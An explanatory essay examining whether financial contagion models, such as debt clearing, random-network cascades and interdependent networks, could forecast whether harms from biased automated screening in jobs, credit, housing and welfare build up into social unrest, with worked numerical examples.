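# Can financial cascade models predict whether harms from biased AI will build up into social unrest?

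## The claim that biased AI decisions could build up into unrest

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts connect, not only because of their separate weaknesses. Economists developed the idea for banks. When one bank fails, its creditors lose money and some of them fail too, so a local loss can threaten the economy. Engineers study a similar pattern in power grids. In the past few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea of systemic risk to people. Companies and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a mortgage, a flat or a welfare payment, and some of these systems treat certain groups worse than others. These writers argue that if the resulting harms feed one another the way bank failures do, they could build up into protests, strikes or riots.

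Finance has mathematical tools for studying this kind of build-up. The claim must be stated more precisely before anyone can try these tools on biased decisions, because its published versions differ on where the harm starts and what part unrest plays.

### From biased decisions to unrest

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct version of the claim. It starts from a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data its successor learns from. In one example, a biased model recommends longer criminal sentences for members of some group. People who have spent longer in prison find it harder to return to ordinary life, so more of them reoffend, and the reoffending enters the data as evidence that the group is dangerous. Earlier research had found that a model's decisions can be more biased than its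 training data. Bohdal and colleagues therefore expect bias to grow with each generation of models, and they sketch a toy formula in which it grows like compound interest.

Bohdal and colleagues add that the same group may meet biased systems in several parts of life at once. They cite an investigation of mortgage algorithms in which applicants of colour were 40 to 80 percent more likely to be refused than white applicants, and a health-management system that gave Black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less sick. In their scenario, bad health leads to worse schooling and worse jobs, and over many years the group is marginalised. People protest. The argument depends most on the next step, in which institutions cannot easily give the systems up because budgets are tight, staff are scarce and other infrastructure has grown around the software. Some of the protesters, getting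 no response, turn to violence. Meanwhile, climate change strains the same society through food prices and the cost of disasters. They point to Syria, where drought may have contributed to the uprising of 2011 and so to the civil war, and they argue that such severe unrest in many countries could endanger civilisation.

Only the early steps are supported by evidence about AI. Besides Syria, the authors mention the French Revolution, the Indian independence movement and the Arab Spring. These cases show that marginalised people sometimes rise up, which hardly anyone doubts, but none of them involved people marginalised by an algorithm. The authors also don't estimate how much bias it would take to cause unrest. They think society can probably avoid the worst outcomes and call for a science of how bias builds up over repeated rounds of training.

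In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a narrower chain, within the welfare state, in more detail. One agency's system labels a claimant "high risk" based on neutral-looking data such as a postcode. Other agencies receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact, and their own systems, which are built similarly, produce the same result. People with the label face more and more checks and delays. Some stop applying, the statistics then show falling need, and the state cuts support. Eventually, trust in public institutions breaks down. The authors expect "a depoliticization of the many and a radicalization of the few".

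Darius and colleagues call the build-up from biased AI decisions to unrest a prospective scenario because, to their knowledge, no welfare office yet runs on networks of interacting AI agents. They have a real case for the early stages in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and its risk scores could pass from one agency to another. But the case fits the last stage, unrest, badly. Organised resistance to SyRI turned into demands for its abolition, and Darius and colleagues treat such movements as a correction that the system's internal checks could not supply. In their scenario, most of the harmed people also give up, which is a bad outcome but very different from unrest.

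### Slow erosion and a trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh supplied the general form of the argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Her accumulative hypothesis locates this risk in "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the familiar view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that a superintelligent machine would cause an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. The usual example is a machine that takes over the world's resources to pursue its goal of making paperclips.

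The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in where the damage starts (one machine, or many ordinary systems), how it spreads (everywhere at once, or through particular clusters of institutions) and how fast it unfolds. They also differ in how much society's health beforehand matters, which affects what evidence to look for. It makes little difference under the decisive hypothesis. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the trigger can be quite modest, and an investigator who studies only the trigger will miss most of the cause.

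Biased decisions play a small part in Kasirzadeh's own illustration, set in 2040, where discriminatory profiling is only one item under violations of rights. Those violations, along with manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses, have already weakened the world when a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Unrest is a stage on the way to collapse in this scenario, whereas Bohdal and colleagues treat it as the main danger. So the accumulative hypothesis offers a pattern for how biased decisions could lead to unrest, with erosion, a threshold and a trigger, but not much direct support for the claim that they could. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the thresholds to other work. Some may object that such a process is too complex to predict, and she replies that the complexity is a reason for monitoring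 and simulation, which may be good advice but does not show that prediction is possible.

A third version, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, concerns polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact, and the result will be large enough to amount to a catastrophe. The middle claim has a simple mathematical form. If H(A) and H(B) are the harms that two factors would cause separately, and H(A, B) is the harm they cause together, then

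H(A, B) is much greater than H(A) + H(B).

The proposed reason is that some harms, such as inequality, damage society's capacity to deal with all the others. Drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales describes how rising inequality leads more people to seek elite positions than there are positions to fill. Those who fail turn against the elite and find support among people whom inequality has alienated. The resulting conflict weakens the state, leaving it less able to deal with other problems.

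In Bales's account, unrest both results from harm and causes more of it. But it arises through effects on wages and wealth, and Bales's list of harms, which is not presented as complete, does not include biased decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. Bales aims only to establish plausibility, and deliberately leaves out interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. A forecast would have to include those interactions.

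In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) centres a critique on that omission. Every feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario reinforces the danger, but people interpret what happens to them, organise, and sometimes change how a technology spreads, as film and television writers tried to do when they went on strike over AI in 2023. Such resistance can stop harm from accumulating. Jedlička also thinks that the gradual scenarios understate the chance of serious conflict, because a movement's ideas can spread fast even while the grievances behind them grow slowly. If so, unrest could break out without much accumulated harm, and an outbreak would not by itself confirm the claim.

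### Five conditions

Biased decisions would build up into unrest in the way these writers fear only if five conditions held: bias exists, it hits the same people, it spreads between sectors, it grows, and it mobilises people. Each condition could hold while the next one fails. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent.

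That bias exists is the best supported of the five. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists documented cases, among them the crime-prediction system PredPol, which disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and a fraud-detection system for childcare benefits that led to false accusations against low-income and minority families. What counts as bias depends on the definition. A common one, equal opportunity, concerns only the people who merit a favourable decision. In lending, it requires that

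Pr(loan | would repay, group 0) = Pr(loan | would repay, group 1),

so that reliable borrowers have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A lender can violate this and still cause no group harm, if group harm means that a group ends up worse off than it would have been without the automated decisions. The human clerks may have been worse. Much of the evidence of bias compares one group with another, whereas the claim about unrest needs a comparison of the same group with and without the system.

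The bias also has to fall repeatedly on the same people. If four systems make mistakes about four different groups, most of those affected will suffer a setback that doesn't ruin them. One reason to expect overlap is that many employers buy their screening from the same few vendors, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*).

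Credit scores are an obvious way for these harms to spread between sectors. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) traces how a score that reflects redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods, can enter automated decisions about hiring, insurance and housing and multiply the original discrimination. It also discusses a lawsuit in which rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program disproportionately harmed people with housing vouchers. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to modify its screening. The settlement leaves the allegation unproven, and although the case shows that one data product can affect a neighbouring sector, it doesn't show how often this happens.

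A harm can be severe, unfair and permanent without being a cascade, because a cascade has to grow. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that large-scale discrimination should still count as a systemic risk, since it affects large parts of a population, compounds across employment, housing and credit, and leaves damage that no software update can undo. They may be right to use the term, but a bank regulator would still want to know whether the losses multiply. So far, the answers to that question are mostly judgements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from biased AI, because whole groups could lose access to jobs, housing or healthcare and their disadvantages could compound over five years.

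Mobilisation may be the hardest condition to meet. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a paper mainly about chatbots, gives three reasons why people overlook slow harms: no single event draws attention, many other causes are at work, and an average can hide a damaged subgroup. Li, Jiang and Liu present this as a reason to take such harms more seriously, but it also weakens the forecast of unrest, because the obscurity that lets the harm build up also keeps people from forming a shared grievance. Someone rejected by software four times may not know that software was involved, or that thousands of others had the same experience.

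### The vocabulary of cascades

A small care home can illustrate the network terms. Its residents need 120 hours of care a week, and five part-time carers each work 24. Each carer is a node, a unit that can fail, and a carer fails by going off sick from overwork. A link is a connection through which one node's failure affects another. The carers are linked because when one drops out, the others take over the missing hours. Each carer's threshold is the workload beyond which they fall ill, and their buffer is the difference between that threshold and their normal 24 hours.

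If one of five carers catches flu, the other four can manage by working 30 hours each. If two catch it, the remaining three must work 40 hours each. These three fall ill if they work more than 38, 44 and 50 hours respectively, so the first falls ill. The last two must then work 60 hours each, and both fall ill as well.

The carers with thresholds of 44 and 50 hours could have coped with the flu, but losing their colleague pushed them past their limits. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. Its tipping point, where a small further change produces a very large failure, lies somewhere between one absence and two. The home would also have closed if all five carers had caught flu on the same morning, but this would have been common exposure, where nothing spreads from carer to carer. Spare staff would stop the cascade, while vaccination would do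 more against the common exposure.

For a person facing automated decisions, the buffer is savings, free time and people who will help. Protest involves another kind of threshold, which is how many others must already be protesting before a given person joins.

### A city with four screening systems

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, automated systems screen job applicants, borrowers, tenants and benefit claimants. The larger employers buy their screening from the same vendor. Banks rely on a credit score, and landlords buy tenant reports that include the same score. The benefits office ranks claims by fraud risk, using address, household and work history. Every year, the operators retrain their systems on the past year's records. Members of a minority group live mostly in two districts and have shorter credit histories, on average, than everyone else.

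A warehouse worker from one of these districts finishes a contract. The hiring system ranks her low, and she gets no interviews. After two months she misses a loan payment and her credit score drops. A landlord's report now marks her as a poor risk, so when her lease runs out she moves in with a cousin. The benefits system flags the change of household, and the office suspends her payments while it checks. By then she has spent her savings.

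Each step in this story is possible but not certain. A small firm that reads applications by hand might hire her in the second week. Her brother might lend her the rent, or a caseworker might spot the mistake. Whether the city has a cascade depends on how often one setback causes the next and how often something interrupts the sequence. Unrest here means collective protest, strikes or riots outside routine politics. Votes and lawsuits count separately because people may bring a case like the one against SafeRent instead of rioting.

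To test the claim, researchers first need to understand how one bank's failure brings down others, and which kind of financial model (a chain of debts, several networks that depend on one another, or a common exposure) is closest to the city's problem. They then need to redefine the model's terms, because a person who is refused by a system differs from a bank that defaults. Next, they can measure whether the four systems reject the same people and whether harm in one sector causes harm in another, and use both measurements to calculate whether the harm dies out or grows. They can then model how harm to people could lead to unrest, and compare the results with what has happened in places where automated decisions went wrong. Finally, they can use what they learn to design tests and safeguards.

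## How one bank's failure spreads to others

Banks lend to one another, so what a bank can pay depends partly on what other banks pay it. This makes the losses from a failure hard to calculate. If bank A can't repay bank B in full, B may be unable to repay bank C. If C owes money to A, it may then be unable to repay A, leaving A with even less to repay B. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how to calculate all these payments at once. Many later models of contagion, the spread of failure from one institution to another, build on their method.

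### The clearing rule

Under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, each bank pays the smaller of two amounts: what it owes, and what it has, including what the other banks actually pay it. A bank that can't pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims. In symbols,

p(i) = min{ d(i), c(i) + Σ a(j, i) p(j) },

where p(i) is the total that bank i pays, d(i) is what it owes, c(i) is the value of its assets outside the network (mortgages, for example), and a(j, i) is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. The sum runs over all the other banks.

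Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, and B owes bank C 100. After some bad loans, A has only 60, which it pays to B. B has 20 in other assets, so it can pay C only 80. A's shortfall of 40 has become a loss of 20 at B, which is B's whole buffer, and a loss of 20 at C. B has now failed too, but the total loss is still 40, because the network spread the loss without adding to it.

The total loss grows if failure itself costs money. If each failed bank loses a quarter of what it holds to lawyers, delays and hurried sales, A loses 15 and pays 45. B then has 65, loses 16.25 of it and pays 48.75. C is short by 51.25 and B has still lost its buffer of 20, so the total loss rises from 40 to 71.25. The increase of 31.25 is the sum of what the failures destroyed at A and B. Anyone studying whether harm grows as it spreads should therefore look for such costs, because a long chain of failures can occur without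 them.

In a chain of banks, one can calculate the losses by starting at the first bank and working forwards, but many real networks contain loops. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) gives an example with four banks. Households owe bank C 160 but pay only 40. Even if bank B paid C the full 100 it owes, C would have only 140 to cover debts of 250. C fails, which brings down D, then A, then B, and B can then pay C only 91.50. This reduces what C has to 131.50, so the losses must be recalculated around the loop until they settle, which happens when C has 130. By then the four banks have lost their combined net worth of 34, and their creditors outside the network have lost 86. These losses total 120, the amount the households failed to pay.

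Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The rule is therefore usable for prediction, since the same debts and the same shock always lead to the same result. When failure has its own costs, though, more than one result can be possible. Suppose two banks owe each other 100, each owes its depositors 20, and each holds 30 in other assets. If both pay, each has 130 against debts of 120 and neither fails. Now suppose both fail, and failure again costs a bank a quarter of what it has. Each receives only 50 from the other, which gives it 80. It loses 20 of that and pays out the remaining 60, of which 50 goes to the other bank. Both outcomes satisfy the rule, so a forecaster who knew every debt still couldn't tell which one would occur. That depends on something else, such as whether people expect the banks to fail.

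The basic rule also leaves out time. *Dynamic Clearing and Contagion in Financial Networks* (2018) adds cash flows that arrive over time, and finds that a stress test using the basic rule may give an inaccurate picture of the system's health. Timing also mattered in the hypothetical city, where the warehouse worker's savings ran out while she waited.

### When one default is enough

To apply the clearing rule, a regulator needs the full list of who owes what to whom, and regulators seldom have it. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, took a different approach and studied networks whose links form at random. In their model a bank has lent a fixed total to other banks and has spread it evenly over j of them, its counterparties. When a counterparty defaults, the bank gets nothing back. It therefore loses 1/j of its interbank assets, and a single default topples it if

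buffer / interbank assets < 1/j.

Gai and Kapadia set the buffer at 4 percent of a bank's total assets, based on the 2005 accounts of large international institutions, and interbank claims at 20 percent. The ratio of buffer to interbank claims is then one fifth. A bank with four counterparties loses 5 percent of its assets when one defaults, which is more than its buffer, so banks with four counterparties or fewer are vulnerable. With five, the loss equals the buffer. With ten, the loss is 2 percent and the bank survives.

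The idea of a vulnerable node comes from a general cascade model that the sociologist Duncan Watts published in 2002. In his model a node, which may be a bank or a person, changes state once a certain fraction of its neighbours has done so. *Local cascades induced global contagion* applies the model to people taking up something new online. Someone with k contacts is vulnerable if their threshold is at most 1/k, because they will then take it up once a single contact has. People with higher thresholds are stable.

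A stable bank stops the spread as long as only one of its counterparties has failed, so at first a cascade has to travel through linked groups of vulnerable banks, called vulnerable clusters. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), Watts's condition for a system-wide cascade is that such a cluster extends throughout the network.

For Gai and Kapadia's banks, one can check the condition by counting how many creditors a failed bank topples on average. If the number is below one, the outbreak dies out. Above one, it can run through the system. Let z be the average number of counterparties. A failed bank has z creditors on average, and each of them has also lent to a random number of other banks. With a buffer of 4 percent, a creditor is vulnerable if it has no more than three other counterparties. So the average number toppled is

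z × Pr(no more than three others),

where the number of others follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of random events, with mean z.

| Average number of counterparties | Chance that a creditor is vulnerable | Creditors toppled per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.3 |

The last column is above one only when banks average between just over one and about 5.8 counterparties. Contagion can spread through the system only within this range. Below it, banks have too few links to pass a failure on, while above it, nearly every bank has spread its lending so widely that one default does little harm. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) likewise finds two transition points for Watts's model, and no range at all if thresholds are high enough.

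The upper limit is sensitive to how the model treats ties. If banks with exactly five counterparties count as vulnerable, the limit rises from about 5.8 to about 7.5.

### Rare outbreaks that reach everyone

Gai and Kapadia also simulated a system of 1,000 banks. For each level of connectivity, they drew 1,000 random networks and wiped out the outside assets of one random bank in each, as a large fraud might. They counted the result as contagion if more than 5 percent of the banks failed. Contagion was most common when banks averaged three to four counterparties, occurring in about 80 percent of runs. When they averaged more than eight, it occurred in at most five runs out of 1,000, but every bank failed in each of those runs.

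Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". The calculation in the table covers only the start of an outbreak, when hardly any bank has two failed counterparties. A bank with ten counterparties can survive one default, but three would ruin it. In a dense network an outbreak seldom gets going, but once it does, several counterparties of the stable banks soon fail. In most epidemic models, by contrast, the risk of catching an infection from one neighbour doesn't depend on whether the other neighbours are ill. Extra contacts only add to the danger in those models, whereas an extra counterparty also spreads a bank's risk.

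A calm record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Contagious crises are infrequent in developed countries, and Gai and Kapadia take this as a sign that real banking systems lie near or above the upper limit, where outbreaks are rare but can be enormous. They wrote this in March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the Bank of England's edition of *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they added that the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone. Two shocks of the same size can also have very different effects depending on where in the system they hit. If harm from biased decisions behaved like this, a forecaster could learn little about a city's risk from ten years without unrest, and the theory would be hard to refute because long periods of calm would be consistent with it.

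How much of this carries over depends on the assumptions. When Gai and Kapadia let creditors recover part of their money, contagion became less likely but otherwise looked much the same. Differences between nodes have a larger effect. Mixed thresholds widen the range of connectivity in which cascades occur. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) finds that under some conditions, if the average threshold is low enough, this range has no upper limit, so adding links never makes the network safe. The limits are also less sharp in networks of ordinary size. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulated cascades that jump from one vulnerable cluster to another and so occur where the theory rules them out.

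The assumption most likely to fail outside banking is that a bank has a fixed amount to lend and divides it among other banks. Gai and Kapadia note that if total lending grew faster than the number of links, more links would always mean more risk. They find such growth implausible for banks, but it is easier to imagine a person's total exposure to harm growing this way. If someone's applications go through four screening systems instead of two, each refusal does not become half as harmful.

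### Small shocks, large shocks and two kinds of connection

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found that a more densely connected network is more stable as long as shocks are small. Once shocks exceed a certain size, the same links spread the damage and make the system more fragile. In an earlier summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2013), they identified the ring, a circular chain of credit, as the most fragile arrangement under small shocks.

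In a small example, five banks each have a buffer of 10, and one fails owing the others 28 more than it can pay. If the banks are linked in a ring, one bank bears the whole 28, fails and passes on a loss of 18. The next bank also fails and passes on 8, which the third can absorb. If the first bank had instead borrowed equally from all four others, each would have lost 7 and none would have failed. But with a shortfall of 60, each would lose 15 and all four would fail. Sharing the loss equally prevents further failures only up to a shortfall of 40, the total of the four buffers. Above that, it would be better if the first bank had borrowed from only one other. That bank would fail, but the remaining three would lose nothing, and creditors outside the banking system would bear the rest of the loss.

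The result for large shocks depends partly on who gets paid first. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, depositors and other outside creditors are paid before banks, so more of the loss stays inside the network. Glasserman and Young (2013) consider this problematic in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, since banks and non-banks own the same kinds of bank debt. Other models even reverse the ranking for the ring. In one by Xavier Freixas, Bruno Parigi and Jean-Charles Rochet, depositors decide whether to withdraw their money. They are less likely to run in a ring, where an insolvent bank can pass more of its losses on to other banks. So to judge whether a network is fragile, one has to know what travels along its links and how people respond, as well as its shape.

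*Financial Networks and Contagion* (2014), by Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, distinguishes two ways organisations can be "more connected". In its model, organisations own stakes in one another, and an organisation whose value drops below a threshold immediately loses more value, which lowers the value of its owners. Integration is how much of an organisation the others own, and diversification is how many others share that stake. Greater integration makes a first failure less likely, because each organisation depends less on its own assets, but it spreads any failure further. Greater diversification at first spreads failures to more organisations through the new links, but eventually limits them, because each stake becomes too small to bring its owner down. The system is most exposed when both are at intermediate levels.

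In the hypothetical city, a landlord's report might rest almost entirely on one credit score, or draw a little from each of ten sources. With ten sources, one bad entry matters less, but errors can come from more places. A single measure of how connected the four screening systems are would hide this difference.

### How much damage direct contagion does

The models so far establish that failures can spread from bank to bank. They say less about whether this adds much to the damage from the original shock. Glasserman and Young's 2013 paper tackles that question by comparing two systems: the real one, and a copy in which they cut every link between banks but leave each bank's net worth unchanged. Both systems then suffer the same random losses on their outside assets. Without knowing who owes what to whom, one can show that

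extra expected loss ≤ δ / (1 − β),

as a fraction of the expected loss in the copy. Here δ is the probability that a shock uses up a bank's buffer, averaged over banks in proportion to their outside assets. β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial institutions. If β is close to 1, a shortfall keeps circulating among the banks. If β is small, most of it soon leaves the network.

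Using 2011 stress-test data on large European banks, Glasserman and Young estimate β at 0.43. If δ is at most 1 percent, the links add at most 0.01/0.57, or 1.75 percent, to expected losses. Bankruptcy costs equal to half of each shortfall, which Glasserman and Young consider large, raise the limit to 4.2 percent. These limits are small even though the measure counts a missing payment again at every bank that fails to pass it on. The proof requires losses to follow one of a broad family of probability distributions, which excludes some with very frequent extreme losses.

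They also calculate a contagion index for each bank, which measures how far its failure can spread. The index equals the share of the bank's debts owed to other financial institutions times (its outside assets minus its buffer). A shock to that bank alone cannot cause a group of other banks to fail if their combined buffers are larger than its index. For the 50 largest European banks in the data, the index averaged 3.2 times the bank's own buffer.

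Even where contagion is possible, coincidence may be a more likely explanation for several banks failing. In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a central bank has outside assets of 150 and a buffer of 10, and it owes 10 to each of four smaller banks, which have buffers of 5. It must lose more than 80 to bring all four down. Suppose a shock is equally likely to destroy any fraction of a bank's outside assets, and that shocks to different banks are independent. The central bank then has about a 47 percent chance of losing more than 80, while the chance that all five banks fail through their own losses is about 61 percent. Real shocks are usually much smaller and tend to hit many banks together, which makes simultaneous failures without contagion even more likely by comparison. If bankruptcy costs equal half the shortfall, a loss of 57 at the central bank is enough to bring down the other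 four, and contagion becomes slightly more likely than coincidence, at 62 percent. An investigator who finds that five connected banks have failed therefore can't assume that the first failure caused the other four. Similarly, when a person loses a job, a loan and a flat within one year, the investigator can't assume that the first loss caused the others.

The simulations of national banking systems that Gai and Kapadia review had more mixed results. Researchers found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. In Italy, few banks could set off contagion, but in the worst cases it reached large parts of the system, and researchers found a similar pattern in Austria. These simulations probably understate how closely banks are connected. The data usually record exposures on one day per quarter and leave out loans made and repaid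 within a day, and national regulators often can't see what foreign banks have lent to domestic ones.

In *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019), Fernando Duarte, Collin Jones and Francisco Ruela of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York applied Glasserman and Young's bound to a network holding about 85 percent of US financial assets. They report that the bound was small from 2002 to 2007, reached 40 percent of the initial losses in the first quarter of 2009, and had returned to its pre-crisis level by 2015.

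These are upper limits, so the true figure for early 2009 could have been anywhere from zero to 40 percent. Among the networks consistent with data for the third quarter of 2008, Duarte and colleagues found that spillovers were about ten times larger in the worst network than in the best. Under the formula, a bound can also jump in a crisis even if no links are added. With β at the European value of 0.43, the bound rises from 1.75 to 17.5 percent when the chance that a shock exhausts a bank's buffer rises from 1 to 10 percent. To forecast harm to people, it would therefore be important to measure how much in savings and support they have left, and to measure it again after a recession.

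### What enlarges contagion

Direct contagion does more damage when the first bank to fail is large, has a thin buffer for its size and owes much of its debt to other financial institutions. But Glasserman and Young conclude that it usually takes another mechanism to produce substantial losses. One is bankruptcy costs, though these have to be quite large. Another is fire sales, in which forced selling lowers the price of assets that other banks also hold. Glasserman and Young put more weight on a third, loss of confidence.

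A bank can lose money on a loan well before the borrower defaults. If the borrower looks weaker, the loan's market value falls, and a lender that values its assets at market prices must record a loss. That loss makes the lender look weaker too. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, attributed roughly two thirds of the losses from counterparty credit risk during the 2007–09 crisis to such revaluations and about a third to defaults.

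The insurer AIG failed in this way in 2008. It had sold banks guarantees against losses on pools of assets, including subprime mortgages. In many cases the losses never grew large enough for AIG to owe anything, but as a payout became more likely, the banks demanded collateral that AIG couldn't provide. Glasserman and Young regard AIG's failure as the event of 2008 closest to a cascade of defaults through a network. The US government kept it from spreading by paying the banks.

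Frightened lenders can enlarge a shock much more than defaults do. In an example based on work by Prasanna Gai, Andrew Haldane and Sujit Kapadia, a bank has 10 in cash and has lent 200 to two other banks. One of its own lenders withdraws 50. The bank's cash covers 10 of this, so it needs to recall only 40 of its loans, but it may recall all 200 if it fears that worse is coming. A withdrawal of 50 can therefore lead to further withdrawals of up to 200, even though nobody has defaulted. Under the clearing rule without bankruptcy costs, by contrast, a loss of 40 did not grow.

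After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a money-market fund that held its debt had to liquidate. Investors then withdrew from other money-market funds, including some that had no direct exposure to Lehman, and lenders throughout the financial system began to hoard cash. A complete list of Lehman's debts would have shown that the first fund was at risk, but not that funds with no direct exposure were at risk too.

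## Choosing between chain, coupled-network and shared-exposure models

A model of defaults follows debts from one bank to the next, so it misses harm that spreads in other ways, as it did among money-market funds after Lehman's bankruptcy. Coupled-network and shared-exposure models cover some of these other ways. In a coupled-network model, nodes in different networks depend on each other to work. In a shared-exposure model, nodes may have no connection to one another but rely on the same asset, supplier or software. The choice of model matters because a remedy that works in one can fail or do damage in another.

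### Two networks that need each other

In September 2003 a blackout spread across Italy. Power stations needed computer servers to control them, and the servers needed electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) uses the blackout to illustrate a model that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues introduced in a 2009 paper with the same title.

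The model has two randomly linked networks, A and B, of the same size. Each node in A depends on one node in B, which depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network. Links inside a network therefore help keep nodes working, whereas links in Gai and Kapadia's model of banks passed losses from one bank to the next.

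Suppose nodes have four links on average and an accident destroys half of network A. Some of the survivors lose contact with the main part of A and fail too, which leaves 40 percent of A working. If A stood alone, the damage would stop there. But the failed nodes' partners in network B also fail, which isolates more nodes and leaves 25 percent of B working. The losses in B then reduce A to 13 percent. When these losses spread back to B, the remaining nodes have too few links to stay connected, and both networks fail completely.

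Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how large the accident must be. If p is the fraction of nodes that survive it and k is the average number of links, a fully dependent pair keeps a working core only if

p > 2.4554 / k.

For a single network, the condition is p > 1/k. With k = 4, a single network breaks up after losing 75 percent of its nodes, and the pair after losing about 39 percent. A single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing, but the pair's core still contains about 31 percent of the nodes just before the limit, and a slightly larger accident reduces it to zero. Near the limit, the simulations that Havlin and colleagues review go through many rounds with little change before the final drop, so counting only the working nodes would give little warning.

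Highly connected nodes make a single network more robust to random failures, but they can make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A well-connected node in one network may depend on a node in the other that has hardly any links. For a given average number of links per node, more well-connected nodes also mean more poorly connected ones.

### When the collapse is gradual

Full dependence is an extreme assumption, since some servers have backup generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a fraction q of the nodes depend on the other network. They found that if q is small enough, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual one, although failures still pass back and forth. For two similar random networks, Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give the critical value as

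q(c) = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1) / k.

With k = 4, the critical value is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5, so there is no sudden collapse if fewer than half the nodes need a partner. With 12 links per node, the critical value rises to two thirds. To judge the danger of a sudden collapse, an analyst would therefore need to know what share of nodes have no substitute for what they get from the other network.

But the formula fails for networks laid out in space. Bashan and colleagues also studied lattices, where each node links only to its four nearest neighbours, somewhat as in a power grid. If nodes can depend on nodes at any distance in the other lattice, even a very small amount of dependence leads to a sudden collapse. When half the nodes were dependent, the lattices collapsed while about half their nodes were still working.

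Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, found that two lattices collapsed gradually rather than abruptly if every node's partner in the other lattice lay within about eight grid steps. At longer distances, a hole that formed by chance could spread until both lattices collapsed. But limiting the distance can also make the lattices collapse after fewer losses. When every node depended on a partner, the lattices tolerated the loss of 41 percent of nodes if partners sat in exactly the same place, 32 percent if they could be anywhere, and only 26 percent if the limit was about eight steps.

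Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) point out in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* that nobody could test this theory on real infrastructure, because experimenters can't control a country's power supply. They describe a laboratory substitute made of two superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. As the temperature rose, each network on its own lost its superconductivity gradually, but when heat could pass between them, both lost it abruptly and together. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can make a physical system change abruptly, but not whether a power grid or a set of public offices meets the model's assumptions.

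### Links that stop cascades

When a power line fails, the current takes other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, so failures in a grid often don't spread from neighbor to neighbor. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared abstract network measures with a model of power flows in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. In the power-flow model, removing ten of the least loaded nodes cut off 5 percent of demand on average, while removing ten random nodes cut off 20 percent and removing the ten busiest cut off 72 percent. These results didn't support an earlier study's argument that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. One abstract measure, the share of generators that a typical node can no longer reach, had a correlation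 of only 0.48 with the size of the blackout, and many disturbances that scored below 10 percent on it caused very large blackouts.

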